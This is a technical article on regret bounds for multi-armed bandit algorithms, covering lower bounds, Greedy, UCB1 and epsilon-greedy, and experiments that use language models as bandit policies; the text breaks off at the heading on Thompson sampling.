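# Regret bounds for bandit algorithms and what they imply when the policy is a language model

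## What is a bandit problem, and what does regret measure?

In a multi-armed bandit problem, or bandit problem, an agent repeatedly picks one of several options and receives a payoff each time. The agent does not know each option's odds and learns about an option only by trying it. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", American slang for a slot machine, because a gambler in front of a row of machines has to decide where each coin goes. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012), in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, trace the subject to William Thompson, who in 1933 was thinking of clinical trials, where a doctor must choose a treatment for the next patient based on how earlier patients fared. Websites now face the same problem when they choose which advertisement or headline to show the next visitor.

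Slivkins (2019) describes the basic bandit problem in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*. An agent has K options, called arms, and T rounds, where T is called the horizon. In each round the agent chooses one arm and then sees a reward between 0 and 1. Each arm has a fixed probability distribution of rewards, and each reward is drawn independently from the chosen arm's distribution. An arm's mean reward is the mean of its distribution. The best arm is the one with the highest mean reward, and the gap of any other arm is the best arm's mean reward minus that arm's mean reward.

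The history is the record of all arms chosen and rewards received so far. A policy is any rule for choosing the next arm given the history, possibly with some randomness. A coin toss that ignores the history is a policy, and so is a language model that reads the history as text.

The problem is hard because the agent sees only the reward of the arm it chose. Slivkins contrasts this with an investor who puts a dollar into one stock each morning. In the evening the investor can look up how every stock did, so there is no need to buy a stock to learn about it. A news site that shows a visitor one headline never finds out whether the visitor would have clicked on another. It therefore has to explore, which means sometimes choosing an arm for the information rather than for the expected reward. Each such choice uses up a round that could have gone to the arm that looks best.

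### Five arms, one of them better

In one bandit problem with five arms, each pull gives a reward of 0 or 1. One arm gives 1 with probability 0.6 and the other four with probability 0.4, so each of those four has a gap of 0.2. In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) used this problem as their main test of language models. They called it the hard instance to distinguish it from an easier one with four arms and a gap of 0.5.

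An agent that doesn't explore does badly on this problem. Suppose it tries each arm once and then always picks the arm with the highest average reward so far, a policy known as Greedy. The best arm pays 0 on its first try with probability 0.4, and at least one of the other four pays 1 on its first try with probability 1 − 0.6⁴, about 0.87. Both happen in roughly 35% of runs. In those runs Greedy never chooses the best arm again, because that arm's average stays at 0, while the average of an arm that has paid 1 can fall but never reach 0. Greedy therefore never sees the rewards that would correct its mistake. When Krishnamurthy and colleagues ran Greedy 1,000 times on this problem for 100 rounds, it never chose the best arm in the last 50 rounds in 48% of the runs. The runs beyond the expected 35% are ones in which the best arm fell behind a little later.

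How should one score a policy on such a problem? Total reward is the obvious candidate, but some problems simply pay more than others. Forty-four wins in 100 rounds is a poor score on the five arms above and an excellent one where the best arm pays 0.45. The usual remedy is to compare the agent with someone who knew the best arm from the start and played it in every round. Write M for the best mean, μ(a) for the mean of arm a, and aₜ for the arm chosen in round t. Regret over T rounds is then

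R(T) = T·M − E[ Σₜ μ(aₜ) ],

where E stands for the average over all the randomness in the rewards and in the policy. Despite the name, the quantity has nothing to do with what the agent feels. It is a shortfall, in units of reward, against a benchmark that the agent could not have followed without knowing the answer in advance.

On the five arms, the benchmark earns 0.6 a round. An agent that chooses uniformly at random earns (0.6 + 4 × 0.4)/5 = 0.44 a round on average, so it loses 0.16 a round, for a regret of 16 at T = 100 and 320 at T = 2000. Taking the arms in strict rotation gives the same figures. An agent that always plays one wrong arm loses 0.2 a round, for a regret of 20 at T = 100 and 400 at T = 2000, the largest possible on this problem. Uniform play incurs 80% of that because it never acts on the evidence it collects about each arm.

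Both policies have regret that grows in proportion to T. The goal is sublinear regret, which grows more slowly than T, so that the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. Good algorithms achieve regret that grows like log T on a fixed problem, and no faster than the square root of KT on any problem.

### Regret as a count of wrong choices

There is a second way to write regret, and most of the theory runs on it. Let Nₐ(T) be the number of times the agent chooses arm a in T rounds (the literature speaks of "pulls", after the lever of the slot machine). The agent chooses exactly one arm per round, so the counts add up to T. That allows both halves of the definition to become sums over arms instead of rounds. The benchmark T·M equals the sum over arms of E[Nₐ(T)]·M. The agent's expected reward equals the sum over arms of E[Nₐ(T)]·μ(a), since each pull of arm a contributes μ(a) on average.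 Subtract one from the other, write Δₐ for the gap M − μ(a), and what remains is

R(T) = Σₐ Δₐ · E[Nₐ(T)].

Regret is the sum, over all arms, of each arm's gap times its expected number of pulls. The best arm has a gap of zero, so it adds nothing. For uniform play at T = 100, each of the four wrong arms gets 20 pulls on average, so the regret is again 4 × 20 × 0.2 = 16.

In this formula, each pull of an arm adds that arm's gap to the regret, so pulling an arm that is nearly as good as the best adds almost nothing. A theorist can therefore bound regret by bounding how often the policy pulls bad arms. In the five-arm problem, all the wrong arms have a gap of 0.2, so regret is 0.2 times the number of rounds in which the policy chose a wrong arm, and a histogram of how often it chose the best arm carries the same information as its regret.

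A slightly more sensible policy than the ones so far tries each arm ten times, then commits to the arm with the highest average for all remaining rounds, breaking ties at random. The fifty trial rounds include forty pulls of wrong arms, which add 8 to the regret. If the policy then commits to the best arm, it loses nothing further. If it commits to a wrong one, it loses 0.2 in each remaining round, which brings the total to 18 at T = 100 and to 398 at T = 2000. Ten samples per arm are not many for a gap of 0.2, and the binomial probabilities give the policy only about a 58% chance of committing to the best arm. Averaged over these outcomes, its regret is about 12 at T = 100 and about 172 at T = 2000. That is lower than the regret of uniform play, but it still grows linearly after round 50 because the policy stays on a wrong arm in about two out of five runs.

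### One run, many runs, many problems

At T = 2000, every run of that policy has a regret of either 8 or 398, and 172 is the average over runs. Regret as defined above is an expectation. The regret of a single run, which Slivkins calls realized regret, is the same sum without the E in front, computed with the arms that run actually chose. It is random and can be far from its expectation, so an experimenter who wants the expectation has to estimate it by averaging over replicates, which are independent runs of the same policy on the same problem.

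Definitions of regret for a single run vary. *Introduction to the Analysis of Probabilistic Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025) uses rewards rather than means, summing over rounds the reward the best arm would have given minus the reward the chosen arm gave. A lucky streak on a bad arm therefore lowers that run's regret. The luck averages out across runs, so the expected regret is the same under both definitions.

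Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi also compare the agent with whichever arm happened to collect the most reward in that particular run, which gives a different quantity. Suppose all five arms had mean 0.5. Every policy would have zero regret under the definition used so far, since no choice is wrong. But over 100 rounds the luckiest arm would collect nearly 56 wins on average, against 50 for any policy, so every policy would have an average regret of about 6 under the new definition, and that figure would grow like the square root of T. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi call this quantity "expected regret" and the earlier one "pseudo-regret". They work with pseudo-regret when rewards are random draws, partly because chance fluctuations alone prevent a proof of logarithmic growth for expected regret. Most of the bandit literature, including Slivkins, uses "regret" or "expected regret" to mean pseudo-regret, and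 "regret" has that meaning from here on.

Bayesian regret averages over problems as well as runs, with each problem drawn at random from a stated distribution called the prior. The choice of prior matters a good deal. An agent that always plays the first arm has zero regret on the five-arm problem with the best arm listed first, which no policy that has to learn the best arm could match. If the arms are shuffled before each run, so that the best one is equally likely to be in any position, the same agent has zero regret in a fifth of the problems and loses 0.2 a round in the rest. Its average loss is 0.16 a round, the same as uniform play. A regret figure therefore describes a policy on a particular problem or distribution of problems, and a low figure on one arrangement may reflect a fixed preference that happened to fit.

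All of this assumes that each arm's mean reward stays fixed. In the adversarial version, an adversary can set the rewards to anything in each round. There is then no fixed best mean to compare with, so regret is measured against the single arm that would have earned the most if played in every round. *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses this definition, stated for losses instead of rewards, to test language models on sequences that aren't drawn from a fixed distribution.

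That benchmark can be undemanding. Let one arm pay 1 in odd rounds and 0 in even rounds, and a second arm the reverse. Sticking to either arm earns half of what is available and has zero regret, since the best fixed arm does no better. An agent that alternates in step with the payoffs earns everything and has negative regret. Where means drift over time, one may prefer dynamic regret, which compares the agent with the best arm of each round separately; Park, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Training LLMs as Better Decision-Making Agents*, adopt it for changing problems. In the alternating example the agent that sticks to one arm has a dynamic regret of half the horizon. (If the agent only learns which of two arms won a comparison, the definition needs changing again, and comes in a strong and a weak form.)

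### A language model as the policy

A language model can take the place of the algorithm without any change to its weights. Krishnamurthy and colleagues began each round with a prompt telling the model that it was in a room with five buttons, labelled blue, green, red, yellow and purple, and that each button gave a reward with a fixed but unknown probability. They also told it the number of rounds and the goal, which was to collect as much reward as possible. In some versions of the prompt, they also called the model a bandit algorithm or reminded it to balance exploration with exploitation. In others, they replaced the buttons with advertisements and the rewards with clicks.

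The prompt then gives the history in one of two forms. A raw history lists the button pressed and the reward received in every past round, so by round 100 it has 99 entries. A summarised history gives only the number of presses and the average reward for each button, which takes at most five lines. In the five-arm problem the summary loses nothing relevant, because the odds are fixed and the order of the wins doesn't matter. It also means the model doesn't have to count. If the odds drifted, the summary would lose information about which rewards were recent.

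Finally, the prompt includes a request for a choice, either as a bare answer or after written step-by-step reasoning. In both cases the model has to put the name of a button between a pair of tags, and the experimenter's program converts that name into an arm. (In one variant, the model gives a probability for each button and the program draws the arm accordingly.) The program then draws a reward of 0 or 1, using the arm's true probability of a 1, adds the result to the history, and builds the prompt for the next round. The model's only information about earlier rounds is what that prompt contains. Each round takes a separate query, so a run of 100 rounds takes 100 queries, and twenty replicates take 2,000.

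The policy is therefore the combination of model, prompt wording, history format and sampling temperature, which controls how random the model's output is. At temperature zero, the model always gives its likeliest continuation. Krishnamurthy and colleagues counted 32 prompt designs from five two-way choices, before varying the temperature. Each combination maps histories to arms in its own way and has its own regret, so "the regret of GPT-4" is at best shorthand for its regret under one combination on one problem.

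To score a run, the experimenter looks up the true mean of every arm the model chose, adds up the gaps, and averages over replicates. This works only because the experimenter wrote the simulation and knows the true means. Park and Chen's group can use regret to select training examples for the same reason: they generate the rewards themselves, so they can work out what the best arm would have earned. The model is never given its own regret, in training or afterwards. The owner of a real website doesn't know the regret either, because they have a log of clicks but not the true click rates. If uniform play on the five arms brought in 44 clicks per 100 visitors, the owner could see from the log that one advertisement was ahead of the others and estimate the loss from that. If the site had settled early on a wrong advertisement, the owner would see a steady 40 clicks per 100, and nothing in the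 recent data would indicate that another advertisement would have brought 60.

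## How small can regret be, and why is slow growth the target?

A policy that has to learn which arm is best will incur some regret. If the policy does reasonably well on every problem, its regret on a fixed problem must eventually grow at least like log T, where T is the number of rounds. For any policy and any horizon T, there is also some K-armed problem on which regret is at least of order √(KT).

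### What a fixed problem costs in the long run

Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins proved the logarithmic bound in 1985. The theorem applies only to consistent policies, because a policy that always plays the first arm has no regret on problems where that arm is best. Lattimore and Szepesvári's *Bandit Algorithms* (2020) defines a policy as consistent over a class of problems if, on every problem in the class, R(T)/Tᵖ goes to zero as T grows, for every power p above zero. Regret that grows like the thousandth power of log T meets this definition. Regret that grows like √T does not (take p = 0.4), and neither does always playing the first arm, which has linear regret on every problem where another arm is best.

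The bound also needs a measure of how fast evidence builds up. The Kullback-Leibler divergence between two coins, one landing 1 with probability p and the other with probability q, is

kl(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)),

where ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose an arm really pays with probability 0.4 and the agent wants to rule out 0.6. A reward of 0 is 1.5 times as likely under 0.4 as under 0.6, and a reward of 1 is 1.5 times as likely under 0.6. On a log scale, then, each 0 adds 0.405 to the evidence for 0.4 and each 1 takes 0.405 away. Six pulls in ten give a 0, so the average gain per pull is (0.6 − 0.4) × 0.405, or 0.081. That is kl(0.4, 0.6). The divergence is zero when the two coins are the same, and for small gaps it shrinks with the square of the gap: kl(0.45, 0.55) is only 0.020.

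Lai and Robbins's theorem, for rewards of 0 and 1, is that the regret of a consistent policy, divided by ln T, ends up no lower than

Σₐ Δₐ / kl(μ(a), M),

where the sum runs over the wrong arms. On the five arms, each wrong arm contributes 0.2/0.081, about 2.47, and the four together contribute 9.9. In the long run, regret is at least about 9.9 ln T, because the policy has to pull each wrong arm at least about 12.3 ln T times.

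A policy that rarely tries an arm collects too little evidence to find out whether that arm is the best. Lattimore and Szepesvári turn this into a proof by running one policy on two problems. The first is the original five arms, where the blue button gives a reward with probability 0.6. The second is identical except that the green button gives a reward with probability 0.61 instead of 0.4, which makes green the best arm by 0.01. Let N be the expected number of times the policy pulls green in T rounds of the original problem.

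1. The two problems call for opposite behaviour. On the original, pulling green in more than half of the rounds costs at least 0.2 × T/2. On the altered problem, pulling green in half of the rounds or fewer costs at least 0.01 × T/2.
2. Only pulls of green help to tell the problems apart, since the other four arms behave identically in both. Each pull of green adds kl(0.4, 0.61), about 0.090, so the expected evidence over the whole run is 0.090 × N.
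3. Limited evidence makes mistakes unavoidable. By an inequality of Bretagnolle and Huber, the probability of pulling green too often on the original, plus the probability of pulling it too rarely on the altered problem, is at least ½ · exp(−0.090 N). This holds for any way of using the data.
4. Either mistake costs at least 0.01 × T/2, so the two regrets add up to at least (T/400) · exp(−0.090 N).
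5. If the policy is consistent, both regrets fall below Tᵖ once T is large enough. That forces N to be at least ((1 − p) ln T − ln 800)/0.090. As T grows the ln 800 stops mattering, and p can be as small as one likes, which leaves N at about 11.1 ln T or more.

Lowering the altered mean from 0.61 towards 0.6 reduces the divergence from 0.090 to 0.081 and raises the required number of pulls to 12.3 ln T. The same argument applies to the red, yellow and purple buttons.

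The proof also shows what happens when a policy explores too little. Suppose a policy pulled green only half as often as the theorem requires. The exponential in step 4 would then be about 1/√T, and the policy's regret on the altered problem would have to grow at least like √T. This increase would far exceed the small reduction in regret on the original problem. Lattimore and Szepesvári prove a related result for bell-curve rewards: if a policy's regret stays within order √T on the neighbouring problems, its regret on the original must still be, to leading order, at least about half the logarithmic lower bound.

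Under this bound, the agent never stops exploring, but it explores less and less often. Each doubling of T requires about 8.5 more pulls of each wrong arm and adds about 6.8 to the regret, whether the run goes from 1,000 rounds to 2,000 or from one million to two. The lecture notes *Bandit theory part I* (2016) simplify the sum to roughly ln T/(2Δ) per wrong arm, apart from a factor that depends on the variance of the rewards. For the five arms this gives 10 ln T, close to the exact 9.9 ln T. A smaller gap increases the regret. Halving it to 0.1 doubles this estimate, because the agent needs four times as many pulls of each wrong arm and each pull adds half as much regret.

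Regret grows logarithmically because the agent doesn't know certain things in advance. Bubeck, Perchet and Rigollet (2013), in *Bounded regret in stochastic multi-armed bandits*, showed that an agent that knows the best arm's mean and a lower bound on the gap can keep its regret below a fixed limit. The two-problem argument shows why. If the agent knows that the best arm's mean is 0.6, green's can't be 0.61. Green could be the best arm only if blue's mean were noticeably below 0.6, and the agent would discover that from its ordinary pulls of blue. The paper also proves that knowing the gap alone isn't enough. Green's mean could be 0.8 with everything else unchanged, and only pulls of green would reveal it. So a language model has an easier problem if its prompt says that the best button gives a reward 60% of the time and the others at least 10 percentage points less often than if the prompt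 leaves the odds unknown.

These results concern the limit of large T. A policy could play the first arm for the first 10¹⁰⁰ rounds and still be consistent. At T = 100 the formula gives 45, but even the worst possible policy loses only 20 on the five arms.

### The hardest problem at a given horizon

The logarithmic bound grows as the gap Δ shrinks, but problems with tiny gaps are not the hardest, because each wrong choice adds almost no regret. A policy that plays a wrong arm in all T rounds loses only ΔT.

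Regret is largest at an intermediate gap, whose size depends on T. Telling apart two coins whose probabilities of heads differ by Δ takes on the order of 1/Δ² tosses. With K arms, the agent needs about K/Δ² pulls to find the best one, and nearly all of them add Δ to the regret, so the search adds about K/Δ. If the run is shorter than K/Δ², the agent can't reliably find the best arm, and its regret is a sizable fraction of ΔT. K/Δ and ΔT are equal when Δ is about √(K/T), and both are then about √(KT). The hardest gap shrinks as T grows because a longer run lets the agent detect smaller gaps.

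| Rounds, with five arms | Hardest gap, roughly √(K/T) | √(KT) | Proven minimum, √(KT)/20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.22 | 22 | 1.1 |
| 2,000 | 0.05 | 100 | 5 |
| 50,000 | 0.01 | 500 | 25 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.002 | 2,236 | 112 |

The last column comes from Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, who prove that every policy has regret of at least √(KT)/20 on some problem with rewards of 0 and 1. They credit the bound to *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem* by Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2002).

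One way to prove a bound of this order is to reuse the two-problem comparison, but choose the second problem based on the policy. In the first problem, one arm is ahead of the rest by Δ. At least one of the other K − 1 arms gets no more than T/(K − 1) pulls on average. The second problem raises that arm's mean until it leads by Δ. Only pulls of that arm help the policy tell the two problems apart, and each gives information of order Δ². When Δ is about √(K/T), the total information is at most a constant, however large T is. The policy therefore goes wrong on at least one of the two problems with a probability that doesn't shrink as T grows, and its regret when it does is about ΔT, or √(KT). Lattimore and Szepesvári describe this as a game in which one player proposes a policy and an opponent reads it and then picks the problem.

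Slivkins proves that the lower bound also holds on average when the best arm's position is random, so it applies to Bayesian regret too. The gap between the best arm and the others is still artificial, because the opponent has to match it to the horizon.

The two bounds don't conflict. The worst-case bound lets the problem change with T, so no single fixed problem has to produce regret that grows like √T. On the five arms, the gap stays at 0.2 as T grows, and a good policy's regret can settle down to logarithmic growth. Lattimore and Szepesvári warn that minimising only the worst-case regret can lead to a policy with much the same regret on every problem, when in practice one wants low regret on the easy ones. Theorists therefore look for algorithms that come close to both bounds, and such algorithms exist.

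### Why slow growth became the target

Given these bounds, an agent without advance knowledge cannot achieve zero regret, or even regret that stops growing. Sublinear regret is the natural target because, in the long run, the agent earns almost as much per round as someone who knew the best arm from the start. On the five arms, a regret of 9.9 ln T averages about 0.04 per round over 2,000 rounds and about 0.0001 per round over a million, while uniform play loses 0.16 per round however long it runs.

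On any one problem, minimizing regret is the same as maximizing expected reward, because the benchmark T·M is constant. Regret is more useful when we want a guarantee that covers many problems. A guaranteed minimum reward has to hold even on the problem where every arm's reward is 0, so it can't be higher than 0. A regret bound avoids this limit because it is relative to the best arm in each problem. For example, if an algorithm's regret over a million rounds is at most 10,000 on every five-armed problem, then its expected total reward is at least 590,000 when the best arm's mean reward is 0.6, and at least 40,000 when it is 0.05.

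Measuring regret also makes guarantees possible in the adversarial version of the problem, where Auer and colleagues made no statistical assumptions about the payoffs. No algorithm can guarantee any particular reward there, but algorithms that randomise their choices can keep regret against the best fixed arm growing only a little faster than √(KT).

Randomising is essential there. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi give a construction that defeats any deterministic policy. In every round, the arm the policy is about to choose gives a reward of 0, and one of the first two arms, which the policy isn't choosing, gives a reward of 1. The policy collects nothing, while one of those two arms gives a total reward of at least T/2. A language model at temperature zero is a deterministic policy if it returns the same answer to the same prompt. Anyone with a copy of the model and the prompt template could work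 out its choices in advance and build such a sequence. The model's worst-case regret against an adversary is therefore linear, however well it does on the five buttons.

### What regret leaves out

A regret bound is useful even though nobody can compute regret outside a simulation. If a theorem bounds an algorithm's regret on every problem in a class, and a website's advertisements form a problem in that class, the bound holds for those advertisements even if the website's owner never learns the true click rates. A regret curve measured in simulation gives no such guarantee, so an owner relying on one has to argue separately that the real problem resembles the simulated ones.

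The benchmark can also be too demanding. With fewer rounds than arms, as on a news site with 10,000 headlines and 5,000 visitors, the agent can't try every arm even once, and for any policy there is a problem on which it loses at least half a unit of reward per round. Slivkins describes setting aside the best 1% of headlines, for example, and measuring regret against the best of the rest. The bounds then depend on that percentage instead of the number of headlines, but they grow somewhat faster in T.

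Regret is a sum, so it doesn't depend on when the mistakes happen. Forty wrong choices on the five arms add 8 to the regret whether they come at the start, at the end or evenly spread. Some standard tricks rely on this. For example, an algorithm that needs to know the horizon in advance can instead restart in phases of 2, 4, 8, 16 rounds and so on, with almost the same worst-case bound. But each restart discards everything the agent has learned, so a patient who arrives just after one may get a treatment that earlier patients had already shown to be inferior. Where this matters, one can require a bound that falls steadily over time on the expected gap of the arm chosen in each round, known as instantaneous regret. Some algorithms satisfy both this kind of bound and a bound on total regret.

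Averaging over runs also hides how much results vary between them. Lattimore and Szepesvári describe two policies, one with a higher expected reward and the other with a much better worst outcome, and point out that a cautious company might prefer the second. The logarithmic target makes this problem worse. In an exercise, they ask the reader to prove that, for normally distributed rewards, if a policy's regret comes very close to the logarithmic minimum, then on some problems the standard deviation of its regret across runs grows almost like √T. Such a policy has low average regret but occasional runs with very high regret. Reporting the spread across replicates alongside the mean partly addresses this problem.

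Cumulative regret may also be the wrong goal. If a company tests two positions for a "buy now" button and will then print the winner in a catalogue, it cares about picking the right version, and sales lost during the test may matter little. The usual measure here is simple regret, the gap of the arm the agent recommends at the end. Low cumulative regret does give a decent recommendation. If the agent picks one of the T rounds at random and recommends the arm it played in that round, the expected gap of that arm is exactly R(T)/T.

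Yet uniform play, though terrible for cumulative regret, does far better on this measure. On the five arms, 500 rounds of strict rotation incur a regret of 80, but the arm with the highest average at the end is the right one in about 99% of runs. As T grows, the chance of a wrong recommendation after uniform play falls almost exponentially. A policy that pulls wrong arms only about log T times has less data on them, so its chance of error falls more slowly, like a power of T. The choice of measure therefore depends on whether the rewards earned along the way matter. They matter for a doctor treating patients or a website that will keep adjusting itself indefinitely, but not for a test run only to reach a decision.

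The hardest objection to answer is that low regret against a fixed arm can mean little when the odds drift. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi describe a stronger benchmark, the best sequence of arms that changes at most S times. It lies between a fixed arm and the benchmark for dynamic regret, which is the best arm in each round. Some algorithms have regret of order √(TKS · ln(TK/S)) against it. With five arms and a million rounds, this comes to about 0.03 a round when S is 10 and about 0.2 a round when S is 1,000, which is too large to be much of a guarantee. In general, no policy can keep up with a benchmark that can change arms freely.

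Strengthening the benchmark doesn't help if the agent's choices change its later rewards. Visitors may tire of a headline they have already seen, and a competitor may respond to a price cut. Adding up the rewards an arm was giving while the agent played others then doesn't show what that arm would have earned if played in every round, because playing it throughout would have changed those rewards. Bandit theory assumes that the agent's choices have no such effect, and problems that require planning ahead belong to reinforcement learning. The assumption holds by construction when a language model presses buttons in a simulation. It fails when the model negotiates with a supplier over several weeks, so regret against a fixed arm doesn't measure how much better the model could have done in that negotiation.

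## Which algorithms reach the bounds, and what do their proofs assume?

UCB1 and Thompson sampling have logarithmic regret on every fixed problem, and their worst-case regret is within a logarithmic factor of √(KT). Greedy achieves neither because it may drop an arm after one bad pull, while UCB1 and Thompson sampling keep trying the arm until the evidence against it is strong.

### Why Greedy has linear regret

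In at least 35% of runs on the five arms, Greedy permanently stops pulling the best arm (blue) because blue returns 0 on its first pull and another arm returns 1. Each of these runs adds 0.2 regret in every round after the fifth. Averaged over all runs, regret is at least 0.07 per round, or about 140 over 2,000 rounds and 70,000 over a million.

The real loss is larger, since blue can also fall behind later. When Krishnamurthy and colleagues doubled the horizon to T = 200, the share of runs in which Greedy never pressed blue in the second half fell only from 48% to 47%, as expected if Greedy never returns to blue in most of these runs. If Greedy permanently abandons blue in 47% of all runs, the average loss is about 0.094 a round.

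Zhou, Li and Wang (2026), in *The Greedy Advantage in Finite-Horizon Bandits*, prove that, with probability one, Greedy ends up playing a single arm forever, and they identify which arm. Suppose we wrote out each arm's future rewards in advance and computed the running average after every reward. Greedy settles on the arm whose running average has the highest minimum, because it abandons an arm for good once that arm's average drops below a level that some other arm's average never falls to. An average moves most in the first few pulls, so a few bad early rewards can make Greedy abandon an arm that would have given thousands of good rewards later.

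A small chance of failure is enough to cause linear regret. *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) gives an example in which Greedy has no regret after the first pulls in 81% of runs and fails with a probability of at least 0.01. Regret still grows in proportion to T, with a large variance. Someone who ran the policy twenty times would probably see no failure.

### UCB1

UCB stands for upper confidence bound. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, introduced UCB1 as a simple variant of an earlier rule by Agrawal. It pulls every arm once. After that, it computes an index for each arm,

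average reward + √(2 ln t / n),

where t is the number of rounds played so far and n is the number of times the policy has pulled that arm. It then pulls the arm with the highest index. The square root is a bonus for uncertainty. It shrinks as the arm collects pulls and grows slowly while the policy plays other arms.

Greedy would fail in a run where green gives a reward of 1 on its first pull and the other four buttons give 0. The table shows the indices over the next five rounds of such a run for one possible sequence of rewards. Ties go to the button listed first.

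| Round | Blue | Green | Red | Yellow | Purple | UCB1 presses | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.79 | 2.79 | 1.79 | 1.79 | 1.79 | green | 0 |
| 7 | 1.89 | 1.84 | 1.89 | 1.89 | 1.89 | blue | 1 |
| 8 | 1.89 | 1.89 | 1.97 | 1.97 | 1.97 | red | 0 |
| 9 | 1.94 | 1.94 | 1.44 | 2.04 | 2.04 | yellow | 0 |
| 10 | 1.98 | 1.98 | 1.48 | 1.48 | 2.10 | purple | 0 |

In round 7, green has an average of 0.5 and blue an average of 0, but UCB1 presses blue because one pull is weak evidence of blue's true average. Greedy would have pressed green in all five rounds. Even if green had given a reward of 1 every time, UCB1 would have switched to another arm in round 9, because green's index would have been 2.02 and the arms with a single pull would have had an index of 2.04.

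The proof starts with the Chernoff-Hoeffding inequality, by which the average of n independent rewards between 0 and 1 exceeds its mean by c or more with probability at most exp(−2nc²). The same bound applies to falling short by c or more. If c is the UCB1 bonus at round t, the n cancels and the bound becomes t⁻⁴, which is one in a hundred million at round 100.

Now suppose UCB1 pulls green although blue is better. At least one of the following must then be true:

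- blue's average is below its mean by at least blue's bonus;
- green's average is above its mean by at least green's bonus;
- green's bonus is more than half the gap.

If none of these conditions held, blue's index would be above 0.6 and green's would be below 0.4 plus twice its bonus, so below 0.6, and UCB1 would pull blue. Green's bonus falls to half the gap Δ once green has 8 ln T/Δ² pulls, which is 200 ln T pulls for a gap of 0.2. After that, UCB1 pulls green only when one of the two averages is off by more than its bonus.

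The inequality assumes that n is fixed in advance, but a bandit policy decides how often to pull an arm by looking at that arm's rewards. It might pull an arm a third time only if the first two rewards were 0. Slivkins imagines that each arm's rewards are written on a tape before play begins, so the inequality applies to the first reward, the first two, the first three and so on, whatever the policy does. One then adds up the chances of a bad average over all possible counts. In round t there are at most t² combinations of a count for blue and a count for green, and each contributes at most 2t⁻⁴, so the chance of a bad average in that round is at most 2/t². Over all rounds, these chances add up to no more than π²/3, about 3.3, however long the run.

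So UCB1 pulls each wrong arm at most 8 ln T/Δ² + 1 + π²/3 times on average. Multiplying by each arm's gap and adding over the wrong arms gives the theorem of Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer:

R(T) ≤ 8 Σₐ (ln T)/Δₐ + (1 + π²/3) Σₐ Δₐ.

For the five arms, this bound is 160 ln T + 3.4. It holds at every T and contains no unspecified constants, which is rare among results of this kind. It is also loose, with a leading constant about 16 times the 9.9 in Lai and Robbins's lower bound. At T = 2,000 the bound is about 1,220, while the worst possible policy has a regret of 400. The bound stays above the regret of the worst possible policy until about round 7,100, and above that of uniform play until about round 9,100. At a million rounds it is useful, because it limits regret to about 2,200, compared with 160,000 for uniform play.

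UCB2, a more complicated policy from Auer and colleagues, can remove much of that factor. The leading term of its regret bound on the five arms can be made arbitrarily close to 10 ln T, but the constant term grows without limit as the leading term approaches that value. They also tried a version of UCB1 that adjusts the bonus to the variance of the rewards seen so far. It did substantially better than UCB1 in essentially all their experiments, but they could not prove a regret bound for it.

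The same argument also gives a worst-case bound. As long as each arm's average reward is within its bonus of the true mean, UCB1 pulls an arm only if its gap is at most twice its bonus. An arm pulled n times therefore has a gap of at most about √(8 ln T/n) and adds at most about √(8n ln T) to the regret. Summed over K arms, this bound is largest when the pulls are evenly split, which gives √(8KT ln T). For any five arms and a million rounds, the bound is about 23,500, or 0.024 a round. Slivkins credits Audibert and Bubeck with an algorithm that removes the logarithm from the bound.

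### Why the bonus has to keep growing

*Bandit Social Learning* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2023) shows that the ln t in the bonus is needed for logarithmic regret. It considers every policy that gives each arm a score within √(η/n) of its average, for a fixed η, and plays the arm with the highest score. Greedy is the case η = 0. Such a policy gets stuck on a wrong arm with a probability that shrinks no faster than exponentially in η, so its regret is linear for any fixed η. For regret to grow logarithmically, η has to increase like ln T, as it does in UCB1. Pessimism, meaning scores below the average, doesn't help.

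Their positive result requires optimistic scores in only a fraction q of rounds. If the scores in the other rounds lie anywhere within the interval, the policy's regret is at most of order T·exp(−cη) + η/q, for some constant c. With η of order ln T, a policy that is optimistic in one round out of ten still has logarithmic regret.

The UCB baseline that Krishnamurthy and colleagues ran against language models has a bonus of √(1/n), with no logarithm, so by Banihashem and colleagues' theorem its regret is linear in the long run. They chose it because it does well in practice. Under UCB1, which does have a regret guarantee, a button with 20 presses at T = 100 has a bonus of 0.68, more than three times the gap. Setting the indices equal suggests that by then UCB1 would have pressed the best button, blue, about 32 times and each of the others about 17 times. Its regret would be about 14, close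 to the 16 of uniform play, which never learns. The version without the logarithm commits sooner, and in 2% of runs, at both T = 100 and T = 200, it never pressed the best button in the second half.

### Epsilon-greedy

Epsilon-greedy picks an arm uniformly at random with probability ε and otherwise acts like Greedy. If ε stays fixed, the average loss per round from exploring does too. With ε = 0.1, the random choices lose 0.016 a round on the five arms, even if blue always has the highest average. This adds up to 32 over 2,000 rounds and 16,000 over a million.

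Auer and colleagues lower ε over time, setting it to cK/(d²t) in round t, where d is no larger than the smallest gap and c is a constant above about 5. The chance of a wrong choice in round t then falls like 1/t, so regret grows logarithmically. On the five arms, with d = 0.2 and c close to 5, the policy plays entirely at random for about 625 rounds, which adds 100 to the regret, and then adds about 100 × ln(T/625). Its weakness is that the user has to supply d. In their experiments the policy was almost always the best when well tuned, but its performance dropped rapidly when it was poorly tuned.

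If the gap is unknown, ε can fall as t^(-1/3) instead. Slivkins gives a regret bound of order T^(2/3) for that schedule, up to a factor that depends on K and log T. This is worse than UCB1's √T rate. The random pulls ignore the observed rewards, so even late in the run, an arm that has returned no reward in fifty tries gets as many of them as a close rival of the leader.

### Thompson sampling

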